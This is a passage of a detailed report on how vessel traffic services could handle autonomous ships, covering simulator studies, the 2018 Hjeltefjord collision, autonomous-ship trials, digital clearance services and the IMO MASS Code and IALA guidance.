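*Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, by Hodne, Skåden and colleagues, describes a later experiment with a ship simulator and a working prototype. People could trust the conversational system less than a human ship's officer, although its answers were coherent. The paper gives three main reasons. The system had no connection to the software that would navigate the ship, so some answers were wrong. Its speech lacked human intonation. And participants felt that it could not collaborate.

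Engineers can connect the conversation software to the ship's real plans, and speech synthesis can become more natural. Collaboration is harder to add because the ship must be able to change its plan when another vessel proposes a better one, and to say what it needs in return.

None of these experiments had a VTS officer on watch talk with software that was also steering the ship. The simulator pilot study used realistic traffic, but a person spoke for the ship, while the GPT-3 test used a real language model with only a still picture of the traffic. A study that combined realistic traffic with a real language model would show whether the officer notices when a ship's movements don't match its messages.

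### What officers do on an ordinary watch

A simulator scenario can include only the problems its designers thought of. To find out what else the job involves, Relling did a field study at Kvitsøy VTS in Norway using cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for uncovering the cues, knowledge and decisions behind skilled work. He published it in 2019 as *How vessel traffic service operators cope with complexity*.

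Relling found that complex traffic requires officers to respond in many ways. They draw on their own experience, teamwork, communication and organisational knowledge (what a centre has learned about its waters and the ships that use them). He bases the claim in his title, that "only human performance absorbs human performance", on this finding.

While Hodne and Skåden spent time with an officer in a VTS centre, at least two misunderstandings occurred. They came up every day, especially with crews who were not native English speakers. When the officer could not make out a call, he replayed the recording before answering, in one case several times. If a caller gave no name, sensors on land showed the direction of the transmission as a line across the chart, and the officer could look for a ship along it.

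The officer also used the shared channel deliberately. When he told a departing ship that it would meet another one later, both ships heard the message and knew about each other. He thought sending each ship a separate message would be more work.

Listening to the radio took up much of the VTS officer's attention. He ate at his desk during watches of eight to ten hours so that he could always answer, and visitors could not ask questions while someone was speaking on the radio. Much of the radio traffic was routine or irrelevant to him. Software could filter out some of it, but if it wrongly removed a relevant call, he would not know he had missed it.

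Local knowledge helps officers notice unusual vessel movements. In the Swedish simulator study, two of the four officers worked with a VTS area that was not their own, and participants said that such movements were harder to recognise in an unfamiliar area. An experienced officer may know that tankers normally turn at a certain buoy and so wonder about one that does not. Designers could build the same pattern into software, but only if it appears in the data or an officer thinks to mention it.

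Experience can also mislead VTS officers. Praetorius and colleagues describe the grounding of the tanker *Maria M* near Gothenburg in 2009. A VTS officer noticed an odd radar track with no AIS data and assumed it was a fishing vessel. About half an hour later, the tanker's crew reported running aground. The ship was outside the VTS area, and the grounding had several causes, but investigators concluded that the officer should have acted on what he could see. His assumption would have been reasonable on most nights. A program that flagged any unidentified vessel heading for shallow water might have prompted him to check.

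Relling also found that the officers' responses varied greatly, because their experience and the situations they met differed. In a presentation at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, he distinguished necessary from unnecessary variation. Variation is useful when, for example, a disabled ferry and a late container ship need different treatment. But if two officers would treat the same late container ship differently, neither its master nor the people who program a MASS can know what to expect. The manager of the centre that Hodne and Skåden visited was trying to reduce unnecessary variation by making officers follow IALA's guidelines for radio messages more strictly.

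### Planning traffic earlier

Officers also have to decide how far ahead to plan. Praetorius and Hollnagel, in *Control and resilience within the maritime traffic management domain* (2014), describe VTS control as a mixture of opportunistic and tactical. An officer in opportunistic control reacts to whatever stands out at the moment, such as two ships about to meet in a bend. In tactical control, the officer follows a plan or procedure over a somewhat longer period, for example by slowing one of the ships before it reaches the bend. The organisation only partly supported strategic control, which looks further ahead.

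In *The contribution of Vessel Traffic Services to safe coexistence*, Relling and three co-authors asked what would have to change before automated ships joined this traffic. They combined systems thinking with participatory design, in which a system's future users help to design it. Experts described a future traffic system in a workshop, and the researchers simulated a traffic scenario and developed a prototype of the system that included an automated vessel.

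They concluded that more standardised traffic would already benefit conventional ships and would be essential once automated ships arrived. The VTS would also have to plan earlier. The presentation of the project at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology lists requirements for the ships as well as reserved routes and time slots. An automated vessel would have duplicate safety-critical equipment, a distinct AIS tag and a conspicuous hull colour. It would also need to be able to hold its position, because the shore centre could stop it.

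If the VTS assigned each ship a route and a time, some of the responsibility for keeping ships apart would move from masters to the VTS. Its officers would then need to know early if a ship could no longer follow the plan.

In a plenary discussion, one participant said of the proposed changes, "this is not difficult, we could do it tomorrow". The remark is encouraging evidence that experts found the proposals practical, but it concerns routes, slots and procedures, most of which need no AI. A prototype can be tested without getting shipping companies to accept delays or settling who pays when a planned slot proves wrong. Such a test also does not show whether an officer could manage automated and conventional ships together through a whole night watch.

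### Testing what officers report

Interviews and field studies can reveal skills that a simulator would miss, such as using one radio call to inform two ships. But officers may not know which cues they rely on, and those asked whether software could replace part of their work have an interest in the answer. The pilots in Midkiff and Hansman's study had no such interest, yet some of the information they called important helped them little in the simulator. VTS officers' belief that they can hear whether a crew has understood should be tested in a simulator too.

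Researchers could test whether hearing a crew's voice helps officers spot misunderstandings by giving officers real replies, some from crews who had understood an instruction and some from crews who had not. Half of the officers would hear the recordings and half would read transcripts. If the listeners spotted more of the misunderstandings, the recordings would contain useful information that the transcripts lacked. If the listeners only felt more confident, officers would have a reason to rely less on tone and more on read-backs and radar.

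Self-interest does not explain everything officers say, since the four in Sweden asked for more capable automation and participants in the Norwegian workshop supported changes that would reshape the job. Researchers also have preferences, and a team that has built an assistant may notice requests for new features more readily than doubts about whether officers need one.

Simulator studies must account for the variation that Relling describes. Officers A and B in the German pilot began contact with the remotely controlled ship five minutes apart, so their average would describe neither officer. A stronger experiment would give each officer the same encounters, with ships closing at the same speed, and vary whether a crew, an operator in an ROC or an AI system connected to the steering replies for the ship. Some officers would start with the crewed ship and others with the AI system, so that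 practice would not favour either.

The researchers would then insert mistakes into some of the replies. For example, the ship might read back 14:30 but act on 14:13, or agree to slow down but keep its speed. They would record whether the officer noticed, how much room the ships had left by then, and what happened to the other traffic.

If 16 officers each faced five such mistakes and caught half of them, the researchers could estimate the catch rate to within about 11 percentage points, provided that the 80 results were independent. They would not be fully independent, because some officers are more alert than others, so the real uncertainty would be larger. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the AI system itself fails in fewer than 1 per cent of exchanges, researchers would need 299 exchanges in a row without a failure, or about 19 per officer. That result would apply only to the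 kinds of encounter they had simulated.

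## What accidents, trials and working services show

Accident investigations, unlike simulator studies, examine real encounters. In a 2018 collision near Bergen, both ships had reported to a VTS and people composed every message, so the case is a useful test of the human communication that automation would replace.

### A frigate, a tanker and a VTS officer

Early on 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* and the loaded oil tanker *Sola TS* collided in the Hjeltefjord, in the Fedje VTS area. The night was clear. Seven of the 137 people on the frigate suffered minor injuries, and the frigate later ran aground and sank. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part one report on the collision on 8 November 2018* (2019) reconstructs the events from radar and radio recordings, data from both ships, and interviews.

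At 02:38, the frigate's watch officer telephoned Fedje VTS and described the ship's route south through the fjord. Norwegian rules let naval ships use a mobile phone instead of VHF when necessary. The VTS officer logged the call and saw a radar echo that he took to be the frigate. He forgot to plot it, the normal next step, which would have made the system track the echo and display its course and speed. The frigate was receiving AIS data but not transmitting any, so the system did not identify it automatically either.

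The tanker was at the Sture oil terminal, farther south. At 03:45, nine minutes after the tanker cast off, its pilot told the VTS that it was departing. The VTS officer zoomed in on the terminal to check whether the tanker had room to turn. His main screen showed more of the fjord to the south than to the north. He saw three ships coming from the south and concluded that the tanker had enough time. The frigate was more than five and a half nautical miles to the north, off that screen.

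The table shows what happened next. The distances are rounded, and some are interpolated from the investigators' figures.

| Time | Distance between the ships | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 03:57:25 | 2,700 metres | The tanker's pilot asks the master for AIS data on the approaching ship; there is none |
| 03:58:03 | 2,300 metres | The pilot asks the VTS for the ship's name |
| 03:58:30 | 2,000 metres | The VTS officer answers that he has only an echo on his screen |
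| 03:58:54 | 1,700 metres | He plots the echo and sees that the ships are on a collision course |
| 03:59:47 | 1,000 metres | He tells the pilot that it may be *Helge Ingstad* |
| 04:00:08 | 700 metres | The pilot tells the frigate to turn to starboard immediately |
| 04:00:11 | 700 metres | The frigate's watch officer refuses |
| 04:00:44 | 300 metres | The VTS officer tells the frigate that it must do something |
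| 04:01:15 | 0 | The ships collide |

The VTS officer took 104 seconds to supply a name, and in that time the ships came about 1.3 kilometres closer. According to the investigators, the frigate could still have avoided the tanker when its watch officer answered the radio, but only if the watch officer made the right decision at once.

### Why the name was not enough

The frigate's watch officer refused to turn because he or she believed the tanker was a fixed object. The officers had discussed its lights while changing the watch between 03:45 and 03:53, and wondered whether they came from a quay, a fish farm or a platform. The tanker's deck lights made its navigation lights hard to see. It was transmitting AIS, and the officer going off watch had read the name *Sola TS* on the display, but the relieving officer took the AIS symbol for a fixed installation.

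When the pilot called and gave the tanker's name, the relieving officer thought the call came from one of the three ships approaching from the south. A turn to starboard would have taken the frigate towards what the officer believed was a platform. The pilot and the officer now had the names of each other's ships, but they were still talking about different objects. The Accident Investigation Board Norway considers that the officer would probably have recognised the danger sooner if the pilot had said that the call came from a tanker outbound from Sture and on a collision course with the frigate.

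The pilot could also have called without knowing the frigate's name. The investigators suggest a call to all southbound vessels just north of the terminal. Voice has an advantage here because a speaker can address an unknown ship by describing where it is. An addressed data message needs the ship's identity, which the pilot spent almost two minutes trying to obtain. The area-wide data messages that Hodne and Skåden proposed could also reach an unknown ship, but only if it had compatible equipment switched on.

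The VTS officer heard the frigate refuse and did not understand why. He assumed that the ships could see each other, and left them to resolve the situation. His later call, "Helge Ingstad, you must do something", contained neither a message marker nor a result for the frigate to achieve. The investigators think a clear VTS order to turn or stop might have changed the response of the frigate's watch officer, since navigators probably give a VTS more authority than another ship. But they also find it natural that the VTS officer stood back, because he could not be certain of the frigate's identity and could not see the lights that had misled its crew.

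An internal review of Fedje VTS in June 2018 had already noted little use of message markers. More training might have produced a clearer call, but the VTS officer still would not have known what the frigate's crew had misunderstood. To find out, he would have had to ask what object lay to starboard, with less than a minute left for the question, the answer and the turn.

### Attention on a quiet night

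The VTS officer forgot the frigate even though traffic was not heavy. Fedje VTS communicated with 20 vessels between midnight and 04:00, which was normal. From the time the frigate entered the area until 03:50, the centre exchanged 11 calls with nine vessels. The officer was on his first night shift after a long period off and had not slept since the previous morning, which the Accident Investigation Board Norway thinks may have contributed.

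The check at 03:45 is the kind of judgement people want to preserve when they ask for a human in the loop. A qualified person considered the traffic and found no conflict. He judged the ships on his screen reasonably, but the screen did not show the ship that mattered. If an approval step had been required, he would have made that decision from the same incomplete display.

Software could improve that picture without making the decision. At 17 knots, the frigate needed about 20 minutes to cover the 5.65 nautical miles to the terminal. A display that selected ships by arrival time instead of distance would have included the frigate when set to look 20 minutes ahead. But it would have needed a track of the frigate to calculate the arrival time, and nobody had plotted one.

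The monitoring system at Fedje could automatically plot ships without AIS in a chosen zone and raise an alarm. The Norwegian Coastal Administration, which runs the centre, had not adopted this function because it was not well enough suited to VTS work. After the accident, it began testing improvements with the supplier. Even an automatic plot might not have lasted, because the frigate disappeared from the VTS radar display for two to three minutes from 03:34. Software can keep tracking a ship through such a gap by estimating its position, but that function also needed further development.

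The frigate's crew had a similar problem. The ship's navigation system could track nearby ships automatically, but crews normally switched this off in coastal waters because it produced too many pointless alarms. The system raised alarms for four other vessels that the crew had selected for tracking, but not for the tanker, which they had not selected.

So both VTS officers and crews had automation available that might have helped, but people had found it unsuitable for ordinary use. A later system would have to detect the dangerous ship with few enough false alarms that officers and crews would not turn it off again.

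### Would a data link have supplied the picture?

If the frigate had been transmitting AIS, the pilot would have known its name at once, and the VTS display would have shown its course and speed. Fedje VTS could also receive encrypted AIS, which warships use to hide their data from ships that lack the key. The investigators consider it highly likely that the frigate would have appeared on the VTS screen if it had used this mode. The tanker's crew would not have seen the frigate's AIS data, but the VTS system displayed encrypted and ordinary AIS with the same symbol, so a VTS officer could have believed that the crew had the same information as he did.

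The AIS data that reached the frigate did not correct its watch officer's mistake. Accident Investigation Board Norway found that AIS and electronic charts had led seafarers to expect everyone nearby to have a complete view of the traffic. VTS officers plotted fewer ships by hand, and people saw less need for the VTS to pass on information. Another data link could strengthen this expectation even if some ships were not connected to it.

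Route exchange might have helped more. The frigate's officer had already described its route to the VTS by telephone, and the tanker was following the usual course out of the terminal. Software could have compared the two routes and found that they came close together, but only if it had the frigate's route in machine-readable form and could match it to an anonymous radar echo. The navy would also have had to share its routes electronically, and it might have been unwilling. Naval ships are exempt from the AIS requirement, and since 2014 the Norwegian fleet had increasingly sailed without transmitting because of the security situation.

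An open radio channel also did not ensure that each crew knew about the other ship. The frigate had a radio tuned to the VTS channel when the pilot announced the tanker's departure, but the investigators found no sign that anyone on its bridge registered the message. The officer responsible for listening was handing over the watch, and the trainee who was navigating was not fluent in Norwegian, the language of the call. The investigators criticise the VTS for not sending out its own message about the departure. Other ships could not overhear the frigate's telephone report, a drawback it shared with addressed data messages.

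The accident weakens the claim that voice automatically gives everyone the same understanding of the situation. It does not show how often overhearing works, because investigators examine the night when it failed, not the many nights when a crew heard a departure message and slowed down. The accident is strong evidence of how these errors combined, but it cannot show whether data messages or voice would prevent more collisions.

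An automated navigator on the frigate would not have been distracted by a watch handover and could have tracked the tanker continuously. But it might have made the crew's mistake too if its software classified a slow, brightly lit object beside a terminal as fixed. Its designers could now test for that case, but only because the accident revealed it.

### Automated ships that needed VTS permission

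IALA's *Developments with Autonomous Ships* (2022) lists ships and trials as of January that year, with notes on the part a VTS played. The best-known is *Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre electric container ship built to carry 120 standard containers between three ports in southern Norway. It was due to start commercial service in 2022 with a crew on board, then become autonomous and obtain certification during a two-year trial period.

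Despite their automation, *Yara Birkeland* and the ferry *Bastø Fosen VI* are still subject to ordinary traffic management. *Yara Birkeland* needs permission from Brevik VTS to enter the area, leave port or anchor. The VTS can attach conditions, such as a departure time or a route. *Bastø Fosen VI*, which can berth automatically, needs the same permissions from Horten VTS.

| Vessel | Who or what was to control it | Part played by VTS |
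|---|---|---|
| *Yara Birkeland*, Norway | Crew at first; remote and autonomous operation planned | Permissions from Brevik VTS |
| *Bastø Fosen VI*, Norway | Crew, with autonomous functions | Permissions from Horten VTS |
| ASKO container shuttle, Norway | Autonomous system, with a ship control room | Simulator practice with VTS staff |
| *Deseo*, Belgium and the Netherlands | Remote operator in Antwerp | Full VTS coverage |
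| *Factofour*, Belgium and the Netherlands | Equipped for autonomous sailing, but only collecting data | Full VTS coverage |
| *Suzaku*, Japan | Autonomous technology, with crew on board and a support centre ashore | VTS in both bays on its route |
| *Soleil*, Japan | Autonomous navigation and berthing, with crew on board | Test area covered by VTS |

"Coverage" means only that a VTS operated in the waters concerned. It does not show how many messages the ship and the VTS exchanged, or whether the VTS officer treated the ship differently. *Soleil*, a car ferry, tested fully autonomous navigation in northern Kyushu on 17 January 2022. The crew on board could have answered every call, so the test can be good evidence about navigation and berthing, but it is not evidence about communication by software.

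The ASKO project dealt with communication more directly. It planned to carry 16 containers at a time across the Oslo fjord, and held simulator sessions in which VTS staff practised communicating with the ship's control room. The sessions prepare both sides for conversations in which the ship's operator is no longer on board. This arrangement is realistic for the first years of remote operation, because VTS officers can keep using voice and control room operators can ask for clarification.

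Several trials did not involve VTS. IALA records no VTS involvement in three Singapore tug projects that tested remote control or collision avoidance in designated trial areas, or in two Finnish ferry trials. An operator near Paris controlled the ship *VN Rebel* by satellite from the quay to a point outside Toulon harbour. The ship was not under VTS supervision, although it was in contact with the military base. Restricted areas are sensible places to test a steering system, but they lack the dense, mixed traffic that VTS exists to manage.

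Some attempts ended because of ordinary mechanical faults, including that of the unmanned trimaran *Mayflower*, which set out across the Atlantic in June 2021. If a ship fails this way in a fairway, the VTS officer has to manage a silent obstacle, however good the ship's communication software is.

No entry in the list describes software that communicated with a VTS on its own. The list dates from January 2022, before current language models existed, and includes plans as well as completed trials. These projects introduced automated ships into VTS areas by automating steering and berthing first and keeping people available to talk.

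### Testing the messages themselves

Finland has worked on the shore side of the problem by building the traffic clearance service that IALA specified, as part of MaDaMe, a Baltic project on digital services for ships. Fintraffic gives the permit to leave port as an example of a procedure the service could handle digitally.

After a year and a half of development, the MaDaMe project's partners began with three days of tests on a bridge simulator in Turku in April 2025 to check whether the traffic clearance service and two other services worked, according to *Piloting of the Digital E-Navigation Services Started in Finland* (MaDaMe, 2025). IALA's *Topical matters* describes the pilot as a test of the whole chain, from the authorities on shore to the user. The project is also testing the services on vessels in the Baltic and trying VDES as a link, according to Sjöfartsverket (2024), the Swedish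 maritime administration.

Testing the whole chain can reveal failures that separate tests would miss. For example, the centre's software may create a valid clearance that the ship's software would accept, but the ship may never collect the message from its server on land. Three days of testing is enough to find a fault that occurs every time, but is unlikely to reveal one that appears only when two amendments cross, a certificate expires and the watch changes within the same hour.

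Building the service also tested the specification. In a paper for IALA's VTS committee, Fintraffic VTS reported problems in version 1.4 of the clearance specification and version 1.1 of the service design, and asked for clarification so that everyone would implement the service in the same way. The report is better evidence of whether the text works than the committee's approval, because developers had tried to turn the text into software.

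The finding supports keeping a person available to resolve ambiguities while the specifications are still changing. It is not a reason to require human approval permanently, because clearer documents could remove the ambiguities for every ship at once.

In February 2026, Fintraffic VTS reported findings from the clearance service in a paper that IALA listed for a meeting of the same committee. China's Maritime Safety Administration submitted its own proposals on the specification for that meeting. Digital clearance had by then moved beyond a paper design, but software that sends a clearance for a VTS officer differs from software that decides whether to grant one. To test software that decides, a trial would have to record how often the officer changed its proposal and whether the change was an improvement.

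### Digital voice and digital VTS

The Japan Coast Guard reported to the same meeting on a field trial of digital VHF voice. Estonia and the port of Rotterdam held earlier trials of digital radio, which IALA (2023) includes in a draft report on digital voice. These trials concern how radio carries speech between people, not how software interprets it.

Digital voice could still change how well people understand one another. On analogue radio, a weak signal gradually fades into noise, and the listener can hear that something is wrong. Digital speech typically stays clear until the receiver loses too much data, then breaks up or stops. A useful trial would therefore measure missing and misunderstood words at the edge of coverage, as well as sound quality close to the station.

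A digital radio can also transmit the caller's identity with the speech. The Hjeltefjord collision suggests that identity alone may not be enough, because the pilot had already given the tanker's name and the frigate's officer connected it with the wrong ship. Marking the speaker's position on the chart would have addressed that confusion. For a MASS, the same mark could help the VTS officer confirm which ship a remote operator was speaking for, provided it showed the ship's position and not the ROC's.

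Korea has moved from plans for a test site to studying digital VTS on a national scale. The research institute KRISO submitted a study on implementing digital VTS services to the September 2026 meeting, according to IALA, and the Korea Coast Guard submitted a separate policy paper on MASS. A national service would have to handle ships with different equipment or none, and ships that have the equipment but are not transmitting, as happened with the frigate in the Hjeltefjord.

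### What a clean record can establish

Supervised trials work well for finding common problems. If a ship's software misreads every tenth clearance, the crew will notice within days. But collisions are so rare that a ship can complete a long trial without one and still be much more dangerous than the ships around it.

Accident Investigation Board Norway reports that ships transmitting AIS made 12,579 passages across a line just north of the Sture terminal in 2018. Suppose conventional ships had one collision in that many passages. A MASS that made ten passages a week would complete 1,040 in a two-year trial. If it had no collisions, researchers could say with 95 per cent confidence only that its collision rate was below about 1 in 350 passages.

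That limit is 36 times the assumed rate for conventional ships. To show with the same confidence that the MASS was at least as safe, the trial would need about 37,700 passages without a collision, which would take one ship 72 years. Even this calculation is generous, because it treats every passage as equally difficult and assumes that the software never changes, although an update could introduce a new fault. The assumed rate is also unreliable, because it is based on one accident in one year and a passage count that left out ships without AIS, such as the frigate.

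Supervision makes the safety record harder to interpret. If the crew takes over whenever two ships come within a mile of each other, the crew deserves part of the credit for the absence of collisions. Those running the trial should count each takeover and record what the software would have done next, as far as a simulator can reconstruct it. A VTS officer who telephones the ROC to correct a strange route also prevents a failure that may not appear in the accident figures.

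Researchers can measure communication problems much sooner than collisions. They could record late answers, rejected clearances, corrected read-backs, lost links and calls in which nobody could say who was controlling the ship. The French rules for trials of autonomous and remotely operated craft, as IALA describes them, require operators to report their results to the maritime administration. If several countries required this and used the same definitions, 20 ships could collect as much data in one year as one ship could in 20 years.

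A comparison would also need figures for conventional VTS. Without them, ten corrected messages from a MASS might mean that its software is unreliable, or that it makes fewer mistakes than crews calling on the same channel. In September 2026, Finnish members of IALA's VTS committee and the International Harbour Masters' Association proposed guidance on demonstrating the performance and contribution of VTS.

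Trials can also stage rare conditions. With a navy's cooperation, a ship without AIS could pass a MASS at a safe distance at night while the ROC is changing watch. Researchers could record when the MASS, the remote operator and the VTS officer each detected the ship, how long each took to identify it, and whether any of them warned the others.

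## What the IMO and IALA have decided

Trials could take decades to show how often autonomous ships collide, but governments have to decide sooner whether to admit them to busy waters. Governments agree on common rules for ships in IMO's committees, while IALA's committees write guidance for the authorities that run VTS. A text these committees accept is good evidence of what experienced officials and practitioners consider necessary, but not that the measures work, because delegates can agree on a requirement that nobody has tested. Gaps are harder to interpret, since the members may have disagreed, run out of time or never discussed the matter.

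### Ships and centres under the MASS Code

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in May 2026, and governments have been able to apply it voluntarily since 1 July. It covers cargo ships subject to chapter I of SOLAS, and their ROCs, where the flag state considers following the existing rules alone impracticable or insufficient. IMO excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft, and invites governments to apply the Code to ships under 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable.

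Chapter I generally concerns ships on international voyages. The Code would therefore not cover *Yara Birkeland*, built to sail between three Norwegian ports, or the ferry *Bastø Fosen VI* unless Norway chose to apply it to them. Both ships need permission from a VTS to move, so some of the first automated ships that VTS officers deal with may not follow the Code.

A ship that follows the MASS Code carries a MASS Safety Certificate. The accompanying record lists the ROCs approved for the ship and summarises how people and systems divide the tasks. Each ROC needs a separate certificate for every MASS it operates. A VTS centre with access to these records could check which ROCs are approved to control a ship, but not which of them is controlling it at that moment.

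Surveyors inspect the ship every year, and again after major changes such as a software update that may affect compatibility. IALA keeps revising its message formats, and a shipowner who reprograms a MASS for a new edition may have to pay for another survey. The rule makes it less likely that an update will introduce an unnoticed fault, but could also discourage owners from keeping up with the formats VTS centres use.

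Once the individual systems of a MASS have passed their tests, the flag state may issue a provisional certificate that lets the ship operate for a set period and in a set area before it has passed its full-scale test. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), delegates were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these certificates. The adopted text assigns them to the flag state, although the VTS that has to manage the test traffic may belong to another country.

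### What the master must approve

Every MASS must have a human master, whatever its mode of operation. Several masters may take turns during one voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. The master must have the means to intervene, and crew or remote operators must always be ready to take over from the software. IMO requires this readiness because it judges that a MASS operating without any human interaction "has limitations". The provision includes no figures on how often software fails or how often people succeed in taking over.

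The clearest requirement for a human in the loop is that the master must check and approve a voyage plan, or a modified plan, before the navigation software may use it. The software can then follow the plan within set limits, and must alert the master if conditions call for a departure from it. The provisions on avoiding collisions do not require the master's approval before the ship turns or slows down.

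These provisions suggest how the invented container ship *Cedar* might have to handle three VTS messages, though IMO did not write the provisions with such messages in mind.

| Message from the VTS | Probable treatment under the Code |
|---|---|
| Keep to the northern side of the fairway | The software can comply by itself if this is within the plan's limits |
| Do not pass the reporting point Delta until 14:30 | Unclear, because the track stays the same but the timing changes |
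| Go to an anchorage instead of the berth | The master must approve a new plan |

The navigation chapter does not define where following a plan ends and modifying it begins, so designers and flag states will have to decide how to treat the second message. If they decide differently, an officer who gives two similar ships the same instruction could get an immediate answer from one and a delayed answer from the other.

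In the clearance exchange at Norhaven, the *Cedar* confirmed its diversion to an anchorage one minute after the VTS centre ordered it. Under the Code, the master would have had to check the new plan within that minute, or the ship would have had to confirm later. The delay would be longer if one master commanded several ships. Suppose a master in an ROC has four ships bound for the same port when an emergency closes it, and needs 90 seconds to check each new plan. The master would approve the fourth ship's plan after six minutes, by which time that ship would have travelled one nautical mile at 10 knots.

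The Code's manning chapter sets no maximum number of ships per master. An ROC that operates several MASS needs a document stating the minimum manning for each ship, and a plan for sharing watches and other tasks across the centre. Each ship's flag state has to approve that plan, so a flag state could require enough masters to handle a port closure. But two flag states assessing the same ROC might each consider only their own ships.

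A working group discussed whether the Code needed separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks, and IMO decided that it did not for now. It is therefore uncertain whether a master could authorise a remote operator to approve routine changes requested by a VTS.

### Links, overrides and records

The connectivity chapter's stated goal is a link between the ship and the ROC that is good enough to monitor or control the ship. The link must be "adequate" for safe operation, given its bandwidth, delay, reliability and resilience, and the weather. The ROC's certificate records the performance the flag state has accepted.

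A ship may relay the VTS officer's VHF calls to its ROC over the same link that the remote operator uses to control the ship. If that link fails, the operator loses control of the ship and the VTS officer loses contact with the operator. Some delegates at the May meeting thought the Code did not sufficiently cover connectivity and network governance. They wanted an analysis of network capacity and an oversight mechanism similar to the one for the maritime distress radio system. Their concern is reasonable, because a flag state can check the service an ROC has bought but cannot easily check how many other ships will use the same network in an emergency.

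People must be able to override the navigation software from any place where they can control the ship's navigation. The override has to be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides. IMO gives this ability to people on the ship or in an ROC, so a VTS officer who sees a MASS turn towards danger still has to persuade one of them to use it.

The Code also requires systems to store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. Investigators could compare these data with the VTS recordings to find out whether a ship's software had received an instruction, misinterpreted it or put another goal first. With a good log, they could learn directly why software had refused to turn, whereas the Hjeltefjord investigators had to work out the frigate officer's reasons from interviews.

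### What the Code provides for VTS

The IMO classes VTS as a "third party", alongside ports and pilots. The provisions on human oversight therefore apply to the ship's crew and remote operators, while other rules cover the VTS officer's work.

A VTS still needs to know when a ship's condition changes. In the Norhaven waiting-area example, the officer sent the *Birch* to where the *Cedar* was programmed to go after losing its link. The Code requires a MASS to be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but that provision does not mention VTS. Under another provision, relevant third parties should have a way to judge which of several alerts is most urgent. This could mean a VTS should receive alerts, but a port should not rely on that interpretation without an agreement with the shipping company.

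The Code also requires that "relevant parties" be told the conditions of a ship's approval, but it doesn't specify who those parties are. If the flag state had counted the VTS as one, the officer at Norhaven might have known where the *Cedar* would wait.

A risk assessment under the Code could reveal the same hazard. IMO lists STPA, the method of analysing who controls what, as a suitable technique, and requires designers to consider failures caused by unforeseen interactions. But an analyst who included only the *Cedar* and its ROC would find the fallback safe. The analysis has to include the port, because the danger comes from combining the fallback with the VTS officer's procedure.

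A transfer of command raises a similar problem. IMO requires that the incoming master have enough time, resources and procedures to understand the situation before taking responsibility for the ship. A careful procedure would include any VTS instructions the ship had not yet carried out, but the provision does not mention them or require either master to tell the VTS about the transfer.

### The road to a mandatory code

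According to IMO (2026), work on the mandatory version is to begin in 2028 and will probably involve a new chapter of SOLAS. IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

In 2022, IMO planned to finish the voluntary code in the second half of 2024 and to have the mandatory one in force on 1 January 2028. The voluntary code was about a year and a half late, and the mandatory one is now due to enter into force four years later than planned, in 2032. At the May meeting, several delegations called the current dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept it, and acknowledged that the 2030 adoption target might need revisiting.

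Before then, IMO wants governments and companies to learn from using the voluntary code in an "experience-building phase". The committee agreed to hold this phase, but the working group ran out of time to design it. Japan proposed a standard feedback form, while One Sea, an industry association, asked for standardised data collection and strict deadlines. Other delegations wanted the phase to be manageable for developing countries, which may lack the experts to oversee MASS. Japan also reported on trials with four vessels and two ROCs, which could supply some of the first data.

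The committee has made no further decisions on MASS because it does not meet again until December 2026. Its provisional tasks for that session include designing the experience-building phase, choosing the data fields for a reporting template and deciding what to ask of six specialist sub-committees, including those for training and for navigation and communications.

The data fields will determine how much the phase can show about VTS. If the template records only accidents and equipment failures, years of reports could fail to show how often a VTS officer had to repeat an instruction or could not find out who was in command. Fields for late replies, corrected messages and human takeovers would be easy to add at the start, but operators could not reliably fill them in later from memory.

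Delegates at the meeting were also far from agreeing on the human role. The Cook Islands objected that the Code paid too little attention to the human element, and asked how IMO would help seafarers who lose their jobs. Other delegations warned against creating barriers to new technology. One thought there was too little experience to decide whether an ROC could count as part of the bridge for watchkeeping. The adopted text lets each flag state decide, which made agreement possible but means two ROCs doing the same work may follow different watchkeeping rules.

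### IALA's discussion paper

IALA's VTS committee began work on MASS in March 2021. By September 2022 it had a discussion paper that grouped the consequences of MASS for VTS by IMO's four "degrees of autonomy", which IMO had used to review its existing rules.

| Degree | Ship | Main consequences for VTS, according to IALA |
|---|---|---|
| One | Crewed, with automated processes and decision support | Minimal |
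| Two | Remotely controlled, with seafarers on board | Data exchange and dealings with several control centres |
| Three | Remotely controlled, with nobody on board | As above, and a possible need to contain the ship in an emergency |
| Four | Fully autonomous | As above, and a possible need to have a control centre take over |

The paper assumes that MASS would have the same duties as other ships to report to a VTS and respond to its instructions, that they would follow the collision regulations, and that they would broadcast who or what was in command. The VTS officer cannot get that last piece of information from a list of approved ROCs.

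The paper's summary suggests that a VTS should be able to "request" that a control centre take over a fully autonomous ship, but in the detailed table the VTS may have to "advise or instruct" the centre to do so. A centre can decline a request more easily than an instruction, so the choice of word affects who decides in an emergency. IALA also assumed that a fully autonomous ship might have no control centre. The MASS Code avoids that problem by requiring a human master with the means to intervene, although a master who is not on board could still be unable to act if the link failed.

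The paper concludes that MASS will probably require no changes to IMO's rules on VTS. One reason it gives is that IMO's review identified no implications for the SOLAS regulation on VTS, but this is weak support because, as the paper also notes, the review did not mention VTS. The stronger reason is that IMO wrote resolution A.1158(32) in 2021 broadly enough to allow for new forms of communication.

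The committee did not intend the paper to solve the problems it identified. It encouraged members to include VTS providers in national trials, in effect asking for evidence that did not yet exist, and planned to send IMO a paper on what shore authorities would need.

### The draft guideline on mixed traffic

The committee then turned to a guideline for VTS providers. A 2024 working draft focused on the next ten years, when IALA expected many crewed ships with automated functions and few ships without crews. The version sent to IALA's Council in December 2024 contains three main requirements.

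The first concerns situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening nearby and how it may affect one's plans. Both the VTS and the ships need it. IALA wants a VTS to be able to display who commands each ship and how to reach them, and to receive and show information from an ROC that has lost contact with its ship. At Norhaven, the *Cedar*'s remote operators could have used such a link to tell the VTS where the ship would go, even though they could no longer steer it.

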